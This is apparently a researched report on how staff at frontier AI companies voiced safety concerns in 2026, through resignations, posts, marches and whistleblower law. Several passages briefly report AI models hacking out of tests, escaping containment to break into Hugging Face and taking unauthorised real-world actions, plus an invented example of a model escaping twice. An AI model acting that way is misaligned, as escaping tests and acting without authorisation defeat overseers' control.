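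Hubinger did not endorse everything Coxon had said. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people reliably does what they want, and was not clearly on track to get one. Outsiders could probably have reached the same view of the company's research by reading its published work. Hubinger supported his other claims with material Anthropic had already published. Its latest risk report rated the danger from present models as low, and the company had said that AI's role in improving AI was growing faster than it expected.

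Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own thread the same evening. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. They carried on, he said, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they thought they were racing less responsible companies. He thought researchers still had no reliable way to align AI and could only "nudge" it towards better behaviour. As evidence, he cited previously reported cases in which models from several developers had hacked their way out of tests. He also linked to "Pacing the Frontier".

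Marks wrote that many staff at AI companies desperately wanted to slow down, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" partly support the first claim. Outsiders have no good way to check the second, because the list doesn't show how worried the junior staff were.

Later that week, people at other companies joined in. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". On Friday 11 September, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, through near-term risks, long-term risks or both. The remarks that The Irish Times quoted were opinions and did not describe either employer. Such statements are the safest to make and contain the least information. They were useful mainly because they showed that people outside Anthropic were also alarmed. By the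 weekend, executives and lawmakers were responding to that alarm.

### What "in a personal capacity" does

Marks began by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity, not on behalf of Anthropic. A disclaimer like this lets readers know that the company did not approve the text and is not committed to it. It also protects the speaker against the accusation of posing as a spokesperson. But it doesn't release them from a confidentiality agreement or stop their employer from punishing them.

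Speaking in a personal capacity also doesn't turn a description into an opinion. If Marks was wrong about how worried senior staff were, he made a factual error even if he was speaking only for himself. The same applies to Hubinger's use of "we" to speak for colleagues, not all of whom had been asked.

Journalists may still ignore the distinction between an employee's views and the company's. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* covered Marks's thread without mentioning that he was speaking for himself, and the word "admit" in its headline makes a personal forecast sound like a company secret. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, used Coxon's and Hubinger's posts to argue that Anthropic's whole strategy was contradictory. That was fair, since the public was interested in Hubinger's opinion because of his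 job, and he could hardly expect readers to ignore his employer.

Speakers also can't control whether the press repeats their caveats. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models was low, and TheWrap and Hindustan Times both quoted this. The New Republic and The Straits Times gave his 10% figure without that caveat, so their readers could have thought he was afraid of current chatbots. Anyone who posts a warning should put the most important caveat in the same sentence as the alarming number, because a reporter may quote only that sentence.

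### Rewriting a secret as a judgement

An employee whose worry comes from something secret can often still explain it in public. Suppose an engineer has drafted this post about an invented incident:

> Our unreleased model got out of its test environment twice in August, and only four people are watching for it.

Every fact in the draft is nonpublic, including the existence of the model. The engineer should first work out what they have concluded from those facts. In this case, it is that AI companies cannot reliably contain new models during testing. Then they should look for public facts that might lead a stranger to the same conclusion. OpenAI has published an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and Nolan reported that models under test at Anthropic had also taken unauthorised actions in the real world. The engineer could therefore write:

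> I don't think any AI company, including mine, can reliably contain its newest models during testing. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's have also done things in the real world that nobody authorised. Outside inspectors should check the containment before these tests start.

An engineer at another company who knew nothing about the August escapes could have written the same thing, which is a good sign that it reveals nothing confidential. But changing "including mine" to "especially mine" would lead readers to look for something that had happened at this company.

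The second version is easier to argue with because readers can check both incidents and decide whether they support the conclusion. But it leaves out that a model escaped in August, that this happened twice, and which company was responsible. The company could reply that it shares the engineer's concern and is working on it, whereas it would have had to respond to the first version by confirming the escapes, denying them or refusing to comment. A lawmaker who read the second version would not know which records to ask for.

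The engineer's public statement leaves out the staff shortage, because there is no published figure to cite. The engineer can at most ask every company to publish how many people monitor its models during testing.

### Why people listen when someone resigns

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views on X by the day after he posted it, according to Axios, and 169 million by the middle of the month. PBS reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views.

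Earlier resignations drew far less attention. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put Coxon's total at 28 times that of Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, which would give Leike about 6 million. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, drew about 1 million in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning* (Particle.news). These are rough figures from a blog and a news aggregator, but the differences are large enough that some error would not change the comparison.

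Clarity may explain part of the gap. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore described Sharma's letter as full of poetry, and it ranged over AI, bioweapons and the state of the world. But Leike was also clear when he said that safety had taken a back seat to new products, and he was better known than Coxon. Coxon had the advantage of speaking weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and colleagues still at Anthropic backed him almost at once.

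In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman offered a more general explanation of what resignation can achieve. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work. Voice is strongest when managers believe that the people complaining might leave.

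A public resignation combines exit with voice, and it can be a costly signal, as Daniel Kokotajlo's was. Coxon noted that people often respond to warnings from AI staff by asking why they are still building AI if they believe this. Someone who has just resigned doesn't have to answer that question. Marks, who had to answer it, wrote that he stayed because he hoped his safety research would make extinction less likely.

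Hirschman also saw that people can't always escape a problem by leaving. A customer who dislikes a brand of toaster can buy another, but a researcher who leaves Anthropic still has to live with whatever Anthropic builds. In such cases, he thought, it makes sense to resign in protest and keep opposing the organization from outside.

Resigning has drawbacks for the cause as well as for the person. Coxon can no longer object in a meeting or threaten to leave, and his knowledge of Anthropic gets more out of date every week. Hirschman's deeper worry was that the people who care most about a problem tend to leave first, although they would have complained most effectively. Suppose managers will delay a risky test if more than half of a 20-person team objects, and 12 people do. If the three most worried people resign and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, only nine objectors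 are left and the test goes ahead.

Staying can also fail. Hirschman, drawing on an account of officials who had doubts about the Vietnam War, described how an organisation can make a dissenter harmless by giving them a recognised role. Everyone expects the objection, listens politely and carries on. A safety researcher who has spent five years as the person expected to raise concerns may no longer be changing anyone's mind.

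### Whether to leave or stay

Coxon ended his posts by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. But Coxon did not explicitly ask anyone to resign, and people can call for different conditions without giving up their jobs.

Two days later, on Thursday 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, who had also worked at OpenAI, addressed people wondering whether to leave too. She encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". Her advice is compatible with Coxon's, but emphasizes what employees can get from a company that still needs them.

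Mishkin was announcing the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. According to The Irish Times, it began as a small, informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". By November it was supporting employees who wanted to organise and looking into other ways to help them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. Neither account includes an example of the group changing a company's decision.

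The case for staying rests on how hard AI company staff are to replace. A company can ignore one worried engineer, but Astral Codex Ten argues that it would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to quit. Wiblin adds that AI companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to retain and hire people. On this view, threatening to resign is more useful than resigning, so an employee who is ready to leave could first name the change that would persuade them to stay.

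Some evidence suggests that pressure from inside works. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported one case in October, using internal messages. Outsiders don't normally see such messages, so successes and failures of this kind are hard to count.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise, the first employees of a frontier AI company to do so. Lovely reported in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that one worker was motivated partly by news that Google was close to a deal with the US defence department. Google made the deal anyway, allowing the military "any lawful use" of its AI in classified work. This shows that staff didn't put enough pressure on Google in time, but not that researchers lack leverage, because a vote to unionise is much weaker than a refusal to work.

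These employees may lose that leverage if AI takes over AI research, as many of them fear, because their companies will need them less. Astral Codex Ten warned that this could begin as early as 2027 and urged anyone who planned to use their position to do so soon.

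## Joining demonstrations

An employee who joins a march shows support for someone else's message. Marching doesn't require approval from a communications department and reveals nothing confidential. In 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race organised four marches in San Francisco, and at each one protesters gathered outside at least one frontier AI company.

### Four marches in San Francisco

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, founded the group. In 2025 he had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

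| Date in 2026 | Where the marchers gathered | What they asked for | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 21 March | Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI | Each chief executive should commit to pausing if the other major labs do | About 150 to nearly 200 |
| Saturday 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The same | Over 200 to about 400 |
| Thursday 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | The city should declare an AI emergency and pause frontier development there | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
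| Saturday 14 November | OpenAI, with rallies in about 20 other cities | The US and China should agree a treaty banning superintelligence | About 150 |

Estimates of turnout vary. Trazzi announced nearly 200 marchers in March, and Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having attended. One of the speakers put the crowd at about 150 in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*. For July, Hindustan Times reported more than 200 protesters in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, while Financial Express (2026) reported about 400, although both drew on the San Francisco Chronicle's coverage. Turnout may therefore have doubled between March and July or hardly grown.

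*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the July march began outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street Bridge to Anthropic and continued to Google DeepMind. Thirteen groups took part. The march's only demand was that the chief executive of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same.

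This demand has two possible readings. If three companies each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep that promise while training models forever, because each is waiting for the others to go first. If each instead promises to pause once the other two have made the same promise, all three must pause as soon as the third makes it. A commenter on the July essay *You Should Come to The AI Protest* preferred the second reading for this reason. Even then, the companies would need a way to check that the others had paused.

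Some companies were already close to agreeing to a conditional pause. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that it would "expect" to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and systems existed to verify it. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), Trazzi complained that expecting to do something isn't a commitment to do it.

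The September march came nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when public interest in worried AI staff was at its height. Trazzi asked company employees to join, but he announced the march only two days ahead and held it on a Thursday morning, when most of them would have been at work. About two dozen people protested, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). A weekday walkout organised by another group, Irreplaceable, drew about the same number to OpenAI's office on 20 October, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). When the march returned to a Saturday in November, about 150 people came, and around 100 more marched in Paris (La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*).

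By then the demand had changed a great deal. A researcher who marched in July was asking employers for a conditional promise, and might well oppose the treaty ban that marchers wanted in November. A colleague's attendance is therefore hard to use as evidence of their views without knowing which march they attended.

### How many marchers worked at the companies?

Nobody appears to have counted the AI company staff at these demonstrations. Hindustan Times mentioned "AI industry professionals" in the July crowd and Financial Express mentioned people working in AI, but neither identified a current employee of the three companies on the route. Those descriptions could also cover start-up founders, academics or students. Aleesa Carbo, the AI researcher named by Hindustan Times, was a Johns Hopkins student on a research fellowship. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand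 development pause* (2026) reported that the March marchers included former employees of AI labs, but didn't say how many.

The speaker who wrote about the March event thought that virtually everyone came because they knew someone else who was going, despite the organisers' work on leaflets and publicity. Many people who worry about AI risk have friends at the companies, so some employees had probably heard about the march from someone they trusted, though that doesn't mean they went.

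Employees may also sympathise without turning up. Trazzi wrote in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that DeepMind staff had supported his 2025 protest internally. This is the organiser's own account, and internal support isn't public dissent. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a separate demonstration against OpenAI's military work, where people who were presumably OpenAI employees walked in and out, carefully avoiding eye contact with the protesters.

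### Five reasons to stay at home

Ronak Mehta published *You Should Come to The AI Protest* ten days before the July march. It answers five objections that company employees might have.

**It could hurt my career.** Mehta replies that no one is likely to lose a job because a background check shows they attended a protest. The exception is someone with strong evidence both that a particular job matters a great deal to their impact and that the employer would reject them for marching. Mehta is probably right about background checks, but informal references are the bigger concern. AI safety is a small field in which a hiring manager can ask a mutual friend what an applicant is like. A manager who thinks a marcher would be difficult can turn them down without giving a reason, and the marcher would never find out why. There is no good evidence on how often this happens, partly because so few employees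 are known to have marched.

**It would look as if I were protesting against my own company.** The essay answers that the company has already supported a coordinated pause in principle, so an employee who marches supports a shared goal. This answer is fairly convincing for Anthropic, given its published statement, but less so at an actual protest. Trazzi led chants containing expletives against Sam Altman and Dario Amodei in July, according to Financial Express, and a colleague watching from the office would hear the chants but not the condition attached to the demand. An employee can make the distinction clearer by carrying a sign that quotes the company's statement.

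Mehta concedes that someone might photograph an employee at a demonstration. California law gives employees some protection for political activity, though other terms might make it useless, and Mehta says the risk isn't zero. The essay's main reassurance is that hundreds of people will be there and the news will move on. But the photographs stay online after the news moves on, and colleagues can recognise an employee even if no newspaper names them.

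The essay also advises employees to bring colleagues, and to agree to go only if enough of the others do. As with a conditional signature, nobody then has to go first. Mehta argues that if ten come, the story becomes "employees attending" and is no longer about one person. Going together protects each individual, but it also makes the group more newsworthy. One engineer can easily go unnoticed in a crowd of 300, whereas a reporter who sees ten from the same company standing together will probably want all their names. Colleagues who go as a group should therefore decide beforehand who will speak to the press, and that person should be ready to refuse questions about what they have seen at work.

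**People will call me a hypocrite.** Mehta replies that working on these systems is what makes an employee's attendance a credible signal. That explains why people might listen to an engineer, but someone can be both well informed and hypocritical. The conditional demand is a better defence. An engineer who says "I will stop if the others do" isn't contradicting themselves by working on Monday, because the condition hasn't been met. This defence is weaker for someone who speeds up the race, such as a researcher who trains larger models, than for someone who tests them. It also doesn't satisfy some of the other marchers. In September protesters called on OpenAI and Anthropic employees to leave their jobs, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*.

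**The crowd will be radical.** Mehta expects obscene signs and chants of "Quit Your Job", but argues that coalitions are like this and that if sensible people stay away, only the noisy ones will be left. A commenter on *You Should Come to The AI Protest* had dreaded an angry, extreme crowd before attending protests by PauseAI's British branch, but met thoughtful people and had detailed conversations with passers-by, although some of the talking points were too simple. Sloan found the July crowd "goofy and polite". Both chose to write about protests they had enjoyed, so they are not a fair sample. Friendly conversations with passers-by also don't reach people who see only the banners on television.

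An employee's association with a protest group can also become more damaging after a peaceful march, because of events the employee can't control. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's US branch, spoke at the March protest. Less than three weeks later came the petrol bomb attack on Altman's home. The man accused of it had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous two years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally, but protest groups still faced questions about it, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

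### What a masked employee signals

Another commenter on the essay suggested that marchers could reduce some of these risks by wearing a mask. A mask makes it harder to identify someone from a photograph, but it also removes most of the reason for wanting employees at a march.

A masked engineer without a sign looks like any other marcher and adds one to the count. Onlookers can't verify a sign that reads "I work at OpenAI", because anyone could write one. Masked marchers are therefore less informative than the anonymous signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", who had to show the organisers where they worked.

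March organisers could copy that method by privately checking employees' badges before setting off and then announcing that, say, 14 current employees of three companies had marched. The public would learn how many employees had taken part, and the employees could keep their masks on. As with a petition, the organisers would then hold a list of names that an employer might want to see.

Even without verification, close colleagues may recognise a masked engineer by their walk or voice, and the engineer can tell a few of them beforehand. Learning that someone they work with cares enough to spend a Saturday protesting might make them more willing to speak up. But an employee could convey that concern to colleagues just as well in conversation.

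### A message nobody can edit

Marchers have much less control over the message than people who sign a joint statement, who can read all of it first. A marcher can read the official demand in advance but can't approve the speeches, the chants or other people's banners.

Before the July march, Trazzi warned readers that the crowd would be mixed, quoting the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half would come from the AI safety movement and half from groups such as opponents of data centres. The marchers were concerned about rents, job losses and environmental harm as well as extinction. An engineer who thinks complaints about water use are mistaken might march behind a banner with those complaints on it.

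Organisers elsewhere treat this variety as a strength. At a London march, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told protesters, "We do not agree on everything", and argued that people should listen when such different groups all want AI to slow down (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). But the groups don't all support the same conclusion, which weakens his argument. Someone who wants fewer data centres near their town and someone who fears superintelligence may both shout "slow down", but a company could satisfy the first by building elsewhere.

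Some participants are uncomfortable at protests that several groups organise together. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but is otherwise optimistic about AI, described mixed feelings about one such protest. AI company employees are likely to have the same difficulty, because many joined the industry believing that the technology could do a lot of good.

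Employees can join a march more easily if it makes a single clear demand. Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because this one asked for something specific that companies could do. A marcher can also bring a sign, which is the nearest equivalent to the comments that signatories could leave beside their names. One July sign read "It would be bad to get into an arms race over AI", which almost any employee could carry, though a photographer may still choose a ruder sign next to it. Employees who need to explain exactly where they agree and disagree should publish their own statement, whether or not they march.

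### A Saturday march and an office sit-in

Joining a legal march on a day off is a mild form of protest, and what happened to technology workers who protested inside their offices is a poor guide to its risks.

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied company offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, where they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They wanted Google to drop Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. After several hours, police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all within a week. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part in the sit-ins. Google said it had confirmed that each person was involved in disruptive activity, and it kept the contract.

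Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 after they protested against its business with Israel. In April two engineers interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event. Microsoft fired one and told the other, who had already given notice, to leave at once. In May it fired another employee for interrupting a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In August protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Within days the company had fired two employees who were there and two more who had joined other protests on its campus.

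Unlike people who march on a Saturday, these employees protested on company property, many of them during working hours, and stopped other people from using an office or holding an event. That gave the companies a reason to dismiss them that did not depend on their opinions. But even a quiet protest may lead to dismissal. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a lunchtime vigil on its campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, saying that it had acted in accordance with company policy.

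The subject of a protest and its organiser also matter. On Thursday 16 July 2026, five days after the big AI march, dozens of members of the Alphabet Workers Union rallied on Google's campus in Mountain View. They delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection against layoffs, and union leaders described a productive conversation, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026). The protesters had a union behind them and did not occupy an executive's office. They were also objecting to their own working conditions, and US labour law protects that kind of objection more clearly than a general objection to what the company sells.

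Participants risk far more in a sit-in than in a march, so a sit-in is better evidence that they are sincere. But it doesn't give the public any new facts. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. Protests had gone on for more than a year by then, and may have made managers more willing to act. But Smith said the review that led to the decision was prompted by an investigation in The Guardian, which had used leaked company documents to report that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The protesters had asked Microsoft to end all its work with the Israeli military, which it didn't do, while the leak identified a particular practice that the company could investigate and stop.

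### Does protest work?

Mehta leaves this question open and offers a reading list compiled with help from the AI model Claude. The listed works are about protests much larger than those in San Francisco.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that almost no campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population took an active part, a pattern now called the 3.5% rule. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people, 30,000 times the highest estimate for the July march. The study also included only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so none of the San Francisco marches would have qualified on its own.

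Part of their explanation does apply to AI. Nonviolent campaigns often won because soldiers, officials and others the government relied on stopped cooperating. AI companies similarly rely on their researchers. A march that persuaded 50 of them to refuse to work on a model would probably achieve more than one that attracted another 1,000 members of the public. The 2026 marches had no visible effect of this kind.

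Daniel Gillion's *The Loud Minority* (2020) treats protest as a signal to voters and politicians. In a related study of elections to the US House of Representatives from 1960 to 1990, Gillion and the sociologist Sarah Soule found that a wave of liberal protest in a district was associated with an increase of about 2% in the Democratic candidate's share of the vote, and that conservative protest helped Republicans. But people may protest where opinion is already changing, in which case the votes would have changed without the protests. Marco Giugni and his co-editors argue more broadly in *How Social Movements Matter* (1999) that it is hard to prove a movement caused the results it takes credit for.

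Andreas Madestam and three other economists used the weather to get round this problem. They compared places where it rained on 15 April 2009, the day of the first nationwide Tea Party rallies against taxes and government spending, with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but was unrelated to their politics. Where it was dry, more people attended, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the following year's elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. This is the most encouraging result for a small march, since many of the rallies were small. But hundreds of them took place on the same day, and the protesters had a party to vote for. AI marchers have no equivalent party, and until November most of them were in one city.

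LaGina Gause's *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022) compared protests in the early 1990s with later House votes and found that legislators responded more to protesters with few resources. Gause argues that because protesting is harder for poorer people, legislators can infer that those who do it care a great deal. By this reasoning, a cleaner who gives up a shift to march sends a stronger signal than a highly paid engineer who gives up a free Saturday. The engineer's expertise gives legislators a separate reason to listen, but only if they know the engineer was there.

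In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), which draws on interviews and observation of protests in several countries, Zeynep Tufekci warns against judging a movement by the size of its crowds. The 1963 March on Washington took months of planning and a large organisation, so the crowd showed politicians what the movement could do next. Organisers can now use social media to fill a square within days without such an organisation. Stop the AI Race, by contrast, draws small crowds, mostly through friends. Its ability to coordinate rallies in some 20 cities by November is therefore a better sign of growing strength than the San Francisco turnout, which was no higher than in March.

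Campaigns against genetically modified crops are closer in subject. *Go Mobilize* draws lessons from them about pausing AI, based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six expert historians. Its author had taken part in AI protests and was less confident about the lessons for AI than about the history. European governments stopped approving new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, after years of protest. But shoppers could also refuse to buy the food, and supermarkets stopped selling it. The public has no such power over a frontier model that a company uses only internally, but the employees who work on it do.

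## What the law and company rules protect, and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

An AI company in the United States can usually fire an at-will employee for an opinion. The First Amendment doesn't prevent this, because it restrains the government, not private employers. Someone fired for signing a statement or joining a march therefore needs a specific law that protects what they did. A few laws might, but legislators wrote them for elections, labour disputes and reports of wrongdoing, so each only partly covers public dissent about AI.

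### Political activity in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's laws matter most. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from making or enforcing rules that keep employees out of politics or control their political activities. Section 1102 bars them from using the threat of dismissal to make employees take up or give up a political activity.

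In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity goes beyond elections to include promoting a cause, and that campaigning for gay rights counted. By that reasoning, the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were engaged in political activity, because they asked the US government to do something. Marching for a treaty would also count. An engineer who posts "My company's newest model is unsafe" is in a weaker position, since a court might see only a complaint about a product. Adding what lawmakers should do about it would make the post more clearly political.

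The employer can still win by showing that it had another reason. When a financial adviser at Morgan Stanley won a seat on a county board, the firm told him to choose between the two jobs and then fired him. Federal courts sided with Morgan Stanley because it objected to the time the office would take, not to his politics. An AI company could similarly argue that it dismissed a critic for mishandling information or damaging its relations with customers.

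Employees in other states may have more or less protection. New York protects people who run for office or campaign for a candidate in their free time, but its definition of political activity doesn't mention causes. Connecticut lets private-sector employees sue if their employer punishes them for speaking on matters of public concern, unless the speech substantially interferes with their work.

### Acting together over working conditions

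The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working lives, whether or not they have a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity. One person can qualify by speaking for colleagues or trying to get them to join in, but not by airing a purely personal grievance. For AI staff, this requirement can conflict with keeping colleagues' confidences, which is easiest when they speak only for themselves. Signing a joint text lets them act together without speaking for anyone who hasn't signed.

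The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks may well be excluded because they lead teams at Anthropic. The senior researchers whose warnings attract the most attention are therefore among the least likely to be protected.

The activity must also relate to working conditions. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the US Supreme Court interpreted this requirement broadly and protected workers who handed out a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests as employees. A demand that the whole industry slow down may be one of them. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter is easier to defend because it addressed confidentiality agreements and retaliation, which are terms of employment. Safety staff who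 asked for enough colleagues to monitor a dangerous test would also have a good argument for protection.

Even a group with a labour dispute can lose its protection by attacking what the employer sells. In the *Jefferson Standard* case, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were negotiating a new contract. They handed out 5,000 leaflets in which they called the station's programmes poor and asked whether it considered Charlotte a second-class city. The leaflets didn't mention the negotiations. The station fired ten technicians, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that it could because the technicians had been disloyal. Three justices dissented, objecting that disloyalty was too vague a test for a labour dispute.

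If five engineers post "Our models are unreliable and nobody should buy them," they have done roughly what the technicians did. They would be safer writing "We don't have enough people to monitor these tests, and managers have refused to hire more," which explains the dispute. However, if the staffing figures are secret, this version may break a confidentiality agreement. Labour law gives employees some freedom to discuss their working conditions despite such agreements, but that freedom is unlikely to cover technical details of a model.

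### The SpaceX letter

In June 2022, employees at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, circulated an open letter inside the company. They called Musk's behaviour on social media a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment, and asked managers to apply the company's rules on unacceptable behaviour to everyone. SpaceX fired several of the people involved.

In January 2024 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the 1935 Act, accused SpaceX of illegally dismissing eight employees. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order freezing the board's case. The board dropped the complaint in February 2026, after another agency had concluded that SpaceX came under the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railways and airlines.

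The board therefore never decided whether SpaceX had been entitled to fire them. The employees had also sued in California in 2024 over alleged sexual harassment and retaliation, a claim that doesn't depend on the board. Their board case shows that a plausible legal claim can take years and still end without a decision. SpaceXAI belongs to the same company, so its staff may also be unable to turn to the board, though it isn't obvious that people who train AI models can be treated like airline employees.

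### Britain and the European Union

British employers need a fair reason to dismiss anyone who has worked for them for two years, and they must follow a reasonable process. The two-year period is due to fall to six months in January 2027. These rules matter at Google DeepMind because much of its staff is in London.

British law also prohibits discrimination over philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change and the duty to act on it could qualify, but it distinguished beliefs from opinions based on current information. An employee's belief that nobody should build a mind more powerful than humanity's might therefore be protected, while the view that this year's models are arriving too quickly might be treated as an opinion.

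Most EU countries also require a reason for dismissal. EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026, to their employer or an authority. It covers public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report produced no action or the danger is imminent. In both places a dissenter is harder to fire than in California, mainly because of ordinary employment law. The whistleblower laws don't help someone who discloses nothing. British courts have held that a protected disclosure must contain enough specific facts, which a statement like "AI is moving too fast" lacks.

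### Why a report can be safer than an opinion

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

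In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility for protection. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may see the same danger as a colleague on the safety team but not qualify. That engineer can still use an older California law, which covers every employee but only if they reasonably believe that someone is breaking the law.

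An employee who knows that a promised six-week safety test lasted only two weeks may now be able to report it safely. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework includes the six-week promise, the employee can report the breach to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't apply if the employee only posts "I don't trust my company's testing" and reveals nothing.

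| What an employee in California does | Law most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a catastrophic danger to the attorney general | SB 53 | Covers only staff responsible for safety risks |
| Gives the same facts to METR without permission | Probably none | METR is a private organisation, not an authority |
| Signs a petition asking the government to pace AI | Labor Code sections 1101 and 1102 | The employer may give another reason for dismissal |
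| Asks with colleagues for safer working conditions | National Labor Relations Act | Excludes supervisors |
| Posts alone that the company's product is unsafe | Possibly none | May be neither political nor concerted |

An employee who takes confidential facts to the attorney general can thus have a stronger claim than one who posts an opinion with no facts in it, even though the second employee is more cautious. There is some logic to this, since an authority can check a report and the law is meant to get evidence to people who can act on it.

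Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend on who receives it as well as what it says. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors invoked the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of listed companies who report suspected fraud. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the Act protected reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press.

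The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and that they would need to show only good faith, not that anyone had broken a law. The bill would protect reports about security lapses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, and about a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if that failure was legal. Covering legal failures would address a complaint in the 2024 letter.

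The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers. That need not hurt the bill, since both parties support it. Even if it passes, it won't protect employees who only give opinions.

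### OpenAI's exit contracts

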